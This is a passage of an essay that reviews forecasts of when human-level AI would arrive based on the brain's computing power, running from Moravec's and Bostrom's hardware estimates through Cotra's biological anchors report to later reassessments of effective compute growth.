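In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, attacks the whole practice of using the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. The essay is an imaginary conversation that begins with Moravec in 1988 announcing that strong AI, meaning AI with human-level general intelligence, will arrive in "2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky has him reason that the brain does 10 trillion operations per second (10 teraops, or 10¹³), that supercomputers will do the same by about 2010, and that AI should therefore arrive then.

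Several readers objected that Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, had allowed forty years for machines to equal people. Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought the mistake came from a sentence about hardware, in which Moravec wrote that on the existing trend a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 teraops before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo relayed a reference to page 68, which has the words "Human equivalence in 40 years". He then skimmed the book and found no earlier date for human-level AI.

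The readers are right. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the opening sentence of Moravec's 1988 book: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that the 1988 book predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years. He therefore expected human-level AI around 2028 and thought it would be common by 2038. Yudkowsky replied to his critics that Moravec might have revised a failing argument between 1988 and 1998, but the 1988 wording is already clear enough.

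Some of Moravec's earlier forecasts failed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, published in the science fiction magazine Analog in 1978, he thought engineers might achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". That would have taken a crash program to connect about a million microprocessors. Moravec later called it implausible that anyone would pay for such a program, and his forecasts changed.

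| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | Price of the machine | Humanlike AI expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10¹² | billions of dollars | about 1988 |
| Around 1980 | 10¹² | millions of dollars | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 | about 2028 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | about 2038 |

Between 1978 and 1998, he pushed his predicted date for AI back by fifty years. Most of that delay follows from two changes in his assumptions, rather than from a retreat as his deadlines approached. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, and he cut the assumed price of the machine at least a millionfold because nobody was going to spend billions of dollars on his idea. Together these changes require a 10⁸-fold improvement in computing per dollar, which is about 27 doublings, or forty years at 18 months each.

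His predictions weren't consistent, however. In 1998 he told Hanson's fellow commentators that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020", 18 years earlier than the date in the preface he wrote that spring. In the 1999 Scientific American version of *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. In the magazine's 2008 version, he expected a robot with a person's intellectual capabilities by 2040.

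### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Bostrom calculated his dates from the fastest computer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes about six doublings, or six to nine years at 12 to 18 months each, and he gave 2004 to 2008 as the date. For his upper estimate he gave 2015 to 2024, which fits the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, about 17 doublings away. He thought AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer than the owners of the best supercomputers.

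Kurzweil was bolder about price. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020.

| Forecast | Speed and price | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million | before 2010 | Reached by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 | by 2030 | Roughly the price of a leading chip's output in 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | before 2030 | Within about a factor of three by 2020 |
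| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Reached in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Reached by 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | around 2020 | About a thousand times too optimistic |

The $6 million machine was a set of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech wired together. Moravec wrote in 2004 that it did over 10 trillion operations per second. By then, several more expensive supercomputers had also reached that speed. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* credits Moravec with a nearly perfect hardware forecast but says computers reached that level in 2008, which is at least four years too late.

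IBM's Blue Gene/L was the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It ran at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, and at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), when it was still the only machine above 10¹⁴. This was slower than Bostrom had come to expect, since in 2000 he had reported that IBM was planning a Blue Gene computer with over 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 2005. Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, and the Chinese machine LineShine, the leader in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), runs at 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Speed doubled a little over twenty times in the 28.5 years from Bostrom's 1997 starting point to LineShine, or once every 17 months on average, which is within the range he assumed. Growth has slowed lately, though, with each doubling from Fugaku to LineShine taking more than two years.

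All these speeds come from Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a large set of equations and its processors stay busy nearly all the time. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test in which processors spend much more time waiting for data from memory. El Capitan, the leader in TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack but only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG, and LineShine's figures also differ by a factor of a hundred. No computer has yet reached Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain on HPCG. The higher figures are probably fairer for AI, because today's neural networks consist mostly of dense arithmetic like Linpack's, but a program that imitated the brain's sparse connections might run at speeds closer to the lower ones.

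The forecasts for a $1,000 computer are harder to check. The V100, the $10,000 graphics chip that Carlsmith used as his example in 2020, did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³, ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in Grace's conversion, or three times as much. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) found that hardware prices had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer term. At the recent rate, a threefold gain takes five to eight years, which would put Moravec's $1,000 machine between 2025 and 2028. Kurzweil needed a thousandfold gain over what $1,000 bought in 2020, which takes 12 years at the longer-term rate and 30 to 48 at the recent one. His forecast erred both because he used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and because he relied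 too much on the price trend.

Moravec's $1,000 is also an oddly low threshold, because employers would want humanlike machines long before they were that cheap. Grace calculates that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour. AI Impacts instead compares a computer with a worker who costs $100 an hour. A computer that runs day and night for three years can compete with that worker at a price of up to $2.6 million. Using estimates of 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, AI Impacts gave a 30 percent chance that computers had already matched it at this price, a 45 percent chance that they would do so by 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would take longer. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would require about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar. AI Impacts put cheap hardware in 2017 at 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, so on Carlsmith's estimate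 employers could very probably have afforded a brain's worth of computing by then.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The camp's hardware predictions were therefore fairly accurate. Its members expected the software to follow partly because they blamed AI's earlier disappointments on slow computers. Moravec blamed the roughly 1 MIPS of computing power that AI programs had from 1960 to 1990.

The price of 1 MIPS fell in those years, but research groups responded by spending less on each computer. The early laboratories had some of the largest machines of their day, which cost around $10 million and ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. By the early 1980s, according to Moravec, many groups were buying 1 MIPS Vax computers for $100,000. A few years later researchers had $10,000 workstations that were just as fast, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could match them. After that there was no cheaper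 machine to move to, and the power available to an AI program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

Hanson asked whether some AI groups had owned much faster machines before 1990, such as the Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors. Moravec had tried one with 4,096 processors. He told Hanson that his robot's mapping program spent so long passing data between them that it never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for his desktop computer.

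Moravec's best evidence is chess, where computer companies lent their fastest machines for publicity. Chess programs improved from dreadful to world champion between 1958 and 1997, while most of AI was waiting for faster computers. He credits a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could examine. He saw a similar pattern in vision. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS, and he expected it to need 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter.

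Computers got faster in the 1990s, but training data and methods also improved. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer from 1992, ran at about 115 MIPS, most of it from special circuits, and was trained on hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Programs for reading printed text used hand-made descriptions of letter shapes at 10 MIPS and learned the shapes from examples at 100 MIPS. Moravec would say that the extra power made learning practical, because a program with many adjustable settings needs a fast computer to adjust them. That is plausible, but speed, data and methods all improved together, so we cannot tell from this history how much each contributed.

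Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, offered Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. The project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but little had come of it. Duch thought a machine needed both speed and the right structure, which was fairly simple for chess and much harder for everyday thinking. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, whereas AI had been short of human brainpower by a factor of about a hundred million. Since no one would expect a mouse to reason like a person, he thought it unfair to conclude much from the failures of machines with far less than a mouse's capacity.

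Bostrom used the same history to argue that AI's past failures didn't mean it would fail in the future. Computers of the 1970s had roughly an insect's computing power, he wrote, and achieved roughly an insect's intelligence. In his view, adequate hardware would remove the cause of the failures. This follows only if inadequate hardware was the sole cause. If AI also lacked good ideas, the failures would have looked the same, and faster machines would have solved only part of the problem.

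### A few learning rules

Bostrom had a separate reason for expecting the ideas to come soon, because he thought programmers could copy the cortex's few general learning rules. Besides citing the rewired ferrets, he pointed out that when young children lose part of the cortex, other areas can often take over its functions, and that people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species.

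He considered the objection that if the cortex is a general learning device, whales and dolphins should have learned more, since they have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. He suggested that a small difference, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, might account for it. Human intelligence also evolved quickly, which left little time to build in detailed knowledge. He admitted that some older parts of the brain are less replaceable. People who lose the hippocampus, for example, cannot form new memories of events or facts.

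A learning system would also need a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply. He was less sure about the structure, which might take a lot of programming by hand, but he guessed that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012.

Neuroscientists have still not supplied a complete recipe, but AI researchers went ahead without one. They used backpropagation, a procedure that works backward from a network's errors to adjust the strength of each connection. In 2012 a network trained this way won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large language models learn the same way today. Bostrom had criticized backpropagation as biologically unrealistic and wrote that, although it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, "it doesn't scale well". He also doubted that anyone could provide the detailed corrections it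 needs, except for specialized tasks. Language models get around this by learning to predict the next word of existing text, which already contains the right answer.

Bostrom was right that a general learning procedure and enough computing power could produce many different abilities without a programmer writing each one, but he was wrong about which procedure it would be and where it would come from. His mistake weakens the hardware camp's case less than it may seem, because the procedure that eventually worked was already in common use when he dismissed it in 1997. One of the most important ideas therefore already existed, but it needed larger computers and more data to work.

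### McCarthy's missing ideas

John McCarthy thought AI didn't need faster computers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an interview-style guide for the public, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Moravec blamed those same 1-MIPS machines for AI's lack of progress.

McCarthy argued that programs can do only what their designers understand well enough to write down. If a computer needs vast amounts of calculation to equal a person at some task, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. Deep Blue could not divide a chess position into parts as people do, and compensated by doing many millions of times as much computation. In Go, where more computation could not compensate, programs were still very bad players, a weakness he called scandalous. He reported that most AI researchers thought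 human-level AI would take fundamentally new ideas, and he concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive.

Moravec had formed the opposite opinion as McCarthy's student, while trying to make a robot see. He recalls that each image contained a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds just to go through every point and hours to match the views from two eyes, while a person does far more in a tenth of a second. A million points ten times a second is 10⁷ points per second, but a 1-MIPS computer carries out only 10⁶ instructions per second, so no program could look at every point that quickly. McCarthy was therefore wrong about any machine that must take in a whole scene as fast as a person does, though he could reply that a good program would ignore most of the image, or that a machine can be intelligent without seeing like a person.

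The question is more open for abstract reasoning. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. By Moravec's estimate, the brain does that much computation in a second and a half. The right program can evidently solve a hard problem with very little computation. But a 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years for the same proof, and few researchers would let a program run that long without knowing whether it would succeed.

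Each man's predictions have partly come true. Go programs overtook the best players in 2016 by combining search with large neural networks, which required both new methods and much more computing power. McCarthy also expected better understanding to produce strong chess programs that calculate less, and programmers have since written them. But the broad abilities he most wanted, such as common sense and the use of language, have improved most in networks whose designers cannot explain in detail how they work. He had assumed people would have to understand these abilities before they could give them to a machine.

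### What happened after parity?

By Moravec's estimate of the brain, the software lagged the hardware by at least 15 years. Computers reached that estimate around 2005, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-3, an early language model that could attempt many kinds of task, until 2020, and ChatGPT followed in late 2022. Many skeptics don't count even these systems as the start of general intelligence.

The length of the delay depends on the estimate. Fugaku had passed Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ by the year GPT-3 appeared, so by that estimate the software arrived almost exactly on time. This looks like a coincidence, because running GPT-3 takes far less computation than that. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and does about two operations with each to produce a word or part of a word, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ in all. At ten words a second, that is 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a small fraction of what Blue Gene/L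 could do in 2005. Training such a model takes far more computation than running it, which is one reason nobody had one sooner.

Moravec's defenders can also point out that he never expected much from the first few supercomputers to match the brain's computing power. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the essayist Gwern Branwen reads Moravec as treating cheap hardware as a prerequisite. On this reading, serious research can begin only when many people have the machines, and it then takes an unspecified time. In 2015, Grace found that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of a brain would cost about $3 an hour to run. GPT-3 came only five years later. This defense is fair to what Moravec wrote in 1998, but it makes the forecast much harder to test, because a prerequisite plus an unspecified delay is compatible with almost any date.

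Grace wrote that if computers passed the brain's level and nothing much happened, we could rule out the possibility that hardware was overwhelmingly important, and start to doubt that it was even fairly important. AI Impacts later counted the 30 percent chance that computers had already reached parity as some evidence against the importance of hardware, though it still thought that being close to parity made human-level AI likely sooner than one would otherwise expect. Matching the lower estimates of the brain's computing power has not been enough to produce human-level AI, but more computing power may still have been the main reason AI improved.

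### Is hardware the main driver?

The best-known statement of this weaker claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI and concludes that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within slightly more than the length of a typical project, a method that can use the extra power overtakes the one that depends on human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

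Sutton's claim resembles Moravec's, but it doesn't estimate the brain's computing power or give a date. It is about which methods will win, so someone could accept it completely and still think AGI was a century away. It also depends on computing becoming cheaper. If prices fall tenfold in 16 years instead of four, researchers who build in human knowledge will keep their advantage for longer, unless someone is willing to spend much more on computers.

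People still cite the bitter lesson when a larger model does well. The blog post *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025) begins with an article that called xAI's Grok 3 another win for the lesson. Such examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because one large model's success doesn't show how well a smaller model with better methods would have done.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, made a more careful case in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. The computing power used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Faster computers also help researchers find better methods by letting them run more experiments, so some apparent progress in software is due to hardware. Shulman concluded that forecasters should consider computing, labor and time, but give computing the most attention.

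Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that algorithms can improve even if the number of researchers stays constant, because the same people can keep making discoveries. She asked whether the search methods of older game programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, if given any reasonable advantage in computing power. If they couldn't, AlphaGo's success required better algorithms as well as hardware.

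Christiano described a test of this kind in chess, comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with the much more recent Stockfish 8. Modern software would have let someone win in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing, and modern hardware running the old software would have cut that spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore seems several times more important. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software matters more, because the old software could hardly reach that level however much computing it had.

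Mark Xu, another AI safety researcher, suggested in the same discussion how both results can be true. Each algorithm improves with more computing power up to a point, and then the gains shrink. Newer algorithms may be only slightly better on small computers, but they keep improving on large ones. On this account, advances in hardware and algorithms each make the other more useful. This fits the history of backpropagation, though Xu had not tested the model. It also explains why there is no single answer to how much of the progress is due to hardware.

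Yudkowsky's argument about dates survives his mistake about Moravec. The arrival of AGI, he writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge. If C(t) is the computing available in year t, K(t) is what people know by then, and R(K) is the computing that AGI requires at that level of knowledge, AGI becomes possible when

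C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can plot C fairly well, but they have no good measure of K and know almost nothing about R. Moravec in effect used the brain's processing power as R. If knowledge is too limited, the true value of R could be far higher, which would explain why human-level AI did not arrive in 2005.

It could also be far below. Yudkowsky is confident that it eventually will be, because a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parts working at once, but the reverse isn't always true. This is a good reason to think human-level AI could in principle run on less than a brain's worth of computing. But we can't infer from it when researchers will know how to build such an AI, so a forecaster who wants a date needs an estimate of R for the software people can actually produce.

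## Can the compute needed for training date human-level AI?

A neural network needs computing power both for training and for use. Running compute is the number of calculations per second a finished model performs, and it is what Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom compared with the brain. Training compute is the total number of calculations needed to produce the model. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its errors. For a language model, this takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, compared with about two when someone uses the model. Training takes far more computation in total because a model is trained on much more text than a single copy would produce in years of use.

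GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A copy producing ten words a second needs 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and would have to run for about 900 years to do as many operations as the training took. Blue Gene/L, at its June 2005 speed, did enough operations per second for nearly forty copies but would have needed about 23 years to train one. A computer as fast as a brain can therefore be fast enough to run a brain-sized network but far too slow to train it. This gives the hardware-parity camp a decent explanation of why AI made no dramatic advance in 2005.

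It also changes what the camp forecasts. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train a model about as powerful as a brain. She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's study. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), her report based this kind of forecast on training compute instead of running compute, and later models kept her method.

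TAI stands for transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in *Grokking Bioanchors*, its guide to the report, that Cotra meant a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI, though the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in a review called *Biological Anchors*, thinks such a model would probably have to be about as smart as a person. In Yudkowsky's terms, Cotra estimated R, the computing that AI requires, for the methods known in 2020, then assumed a rate at which better methods would reduce it.

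### The size of the model

Cotra raised Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s tenfold, to 10¹⁶, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain. She counted FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second gets through about a thousand subjective seconds in each real second.

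The tenfold adjustment rests partly on comparisons between AI systems and animals. Cotra judged, for example, that a program that played the video game StarCraft used about as much computing power as a honeybee and was about as impressive. She also compared machines with living things that do the same job. Dialysis machines, for instance, are less efficient than kidneys, while solar panels are more efficient than leaves. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most comparisons of this second kind would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. They are therefore poor evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020, which is what Cotra needed to know.

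Cotra then estimated the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. She expected a humanlike model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. A synapse receives a spike roughly that often, people speak and read at two to four words a second, and they react to events within 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

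### Horizon length

A larger network needs more feedback to set its parameters. Cotra wrote the total computation as:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. KP^α is the number of useful pieces of feedback that a network with P parameters needs, where K and α are constants she estimated from theory and experiments on existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs for each piece of feedback.

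AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of H as the average amount of data a model must process before anyone can judge, to a chosen degree of certainty, "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance". A perturbation is a small change. When a network learns to predict the next word, every word provides some feedback, so H can be about a second. If a network could learn only from whether a company it started had succeeded ten years later, H would be about 300 million seconds, and training would take 300 million times as much computation.

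The horizon can be much shorter than the task. Cotra's example is a model that answers customer service calls. A call lasts a few minutes, but she expected the horizon to be well below that, because much of the training would go into learning to produce sensible English, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

Later summaries have blurred this distinction. Alexander's February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats the horizon as how far ahead an AI must be able to plan. He argues that we can rule out a horizon of seconds because the research group METR has found that AI already completes tasks that take people hours. That doesn't follow, because METR measures how long a task takes a person, and a model trained with feedback on every word might still learn to do a day's work.

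Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. She thought that models trained on short horizons could automate more than 5 percent of paid work or make it much more efficient. But a transformative model might need abilities that evolved by natural selection over generations lasting many years, and feedback on those abilities might be equally slow.

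She grouped the possible horizons into short (1 to 10³ seconds), medium (10³ to 10⁶ seconds, or up to about 12 days) and long (10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds, or up to about 32 years). Alexander's 2022 review simplifies her formula to H × 10³⁰ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the three ranges are about 30 seconds, 30,000 seconds and 30 million seconds, which give 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Each result is within about a factor of three of the corresponding median that Epoch AI reports from Cotra's full calculation.

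Even at the short-horizon median of 10³² FLOP, training one model would take Japan's Fugaku supercomputer about 8 million years, although it does enough operations per second to run forty such models at once.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later study by an Epoch AI researcher, tentatively concludes that forecasters can't in practice use horizon length (H) to predict training compute. H is hard to measure, and developers can save an unknown amount of compute with methods such as curriculum learning, in which a model starts on easier tasks. This is a serious problem for Cotra's forecast, because the required compute varies by up to nine orders of magnitude across her range for H.

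### The other anchors

Cotra derived the requirement from biology in six ways, which she called anchors. Three of them are the calculation above with short, medium and long horizons.

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what GPT-3 took. Cotra thought this was far too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because someone would probably have built transformative AI already if so little computation were enough. Epoch AI gives her adjusted median as about 10²⁸ FLOP.

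The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²⁰ were alive at any moment and that each did 10⁵ FLOP/s, a typical figure for a nematode worm. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She ignored larger animals because there have been too few to affect the total much.

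The genome anchor assumes a long horizon and a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Cotra reasoned that evolution searched among compact genomes that could grow into large brains, and that AI researchers might be able to do something similar. Alexander was skeptical, partly because a Japanese flowering plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
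|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights, taken from Alexander's summary, are Cotra's judgments of how plausible each anchor is. Epoch AI's summary lists 15 percent for the short horizon and 20 percent for the long one, but the three neural network anchors total 65 percent in both summaries. Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

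### When could someone afford it?

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, training a model with 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, which is many times the output of the world economy. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
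- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

The third assumption may look extravagant, but the United States spent about 0.5 percent of its GDP on the Manhattan Project at its height.

These assumptions roughly reproduce the date for the medium-horizon anchor. Prices halve twice between 2020 and 2025, so $1 billion then buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computation required also halves every 2.5 years, that is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This adjusted quantity, called effective compute, still has to grow by a factor of about 20 million. After 2025, cheaper computation and better algorithms each multiply it by 1.32 a year, and higher spending multiplies it by 1.41, for a combined factor of about 2.5. At that rate the remaining growth takes 19 years, which gives 2044.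 The limits on each trend would delay this somewhat.

Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 percent chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She posted the report for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

Alexander changed several inputs at once. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor none, limited spending to 0.1 percent of GDP, and assumed faster progress in algorithms but slower progress in chips. Some of these changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so they partly canceled out, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The small shift is therefore little evidence that the forecast is robust.

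### What went wrong?

By early 2026, many forecasters expected AGI well before 2050, and Alexander asked why Cotra's date now looked so late. He concluded that she had mostly been right about money and chips but badly wrong about algorithms. By his account, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much physical compute and algorithms became three times as efficient. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year, as had Tom Davidson, who had extended her model to include AI's contribution to AI research.

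Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, covering that distance takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years. This is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, so a forecast starting in 2020 changes from 2042 to 2032. The same calculation, starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and ignoring all limits on growth, gives a date for each anchor:

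| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The median compute estimates for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, but at the faster rate, effective compute would grow by that much in only five years. The lifetime anchor looks too low, since effective compute should have passed its median around 2025 and nothing like an industrial revolution has followed yet.

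Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025), but Crox's figures are different. Crox writes that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms improving about threefold. He puts the growth in Davidson's original model at 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also imply about 2.5-fold growth. Alexander uses 3.6 both for the actual growth in physical compute and for the expected growth in effective compute, and the second use is probably a mistake. The contrast is even greater with Crox's figures, since effective compute would take 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 2.5-fold a year and 11 years at 12-fold.

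Cotra, however, expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterward, so a single growth rate does not summarize her forecast fairly. Going from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷ in 2025 requires nearly sevenfold growth a year. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute would have reached 1.4 × 10²⁸ by 2025, about nine times as much. That puts actual effective compute only two or three years ahead of her schedule. Her spending forecast may even have been too high, since a commenter on Crox's article cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's largest models of 2025, cost $400 million to train.

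Most of the difference in dates therefore comes from the years after 2025, when Cotra expected growth to slow. It has slowed somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Cotra's assumptions imply that physical compute for the largest training run will grow 1.9-fold a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that hardware is still growing faster than she expected.

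Alexander's explanation also leaves out one of the two changes Crox made to Davidson's model. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then lowered the training compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He based the new figure on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimate that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more compute. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. Crox's overall forecast, after allowing for slower growth and other scenarios, is around 2030.

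This matters because the biological anchors were supposed to provide the requirement. Crox got a date of 2030 from Davidson's model partly by replacing a figure derived from the brain with one based on what AI could already do. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 with up-to-date growth rates, which suggests that the anchors were sound and only the rates needed fixing, but Crox changed more than the rates. Crox's replacement figure may be better, but he calls the change debatable and admits that the 2.5 percent is hard to ground in evidence.

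### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on image recognition because it had a clear test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model. Progress might also have to come separately in vision, language and movement.

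Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured rate varies by a factor of ten depending on the task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings, but there was much more room for improvement at the frontier.

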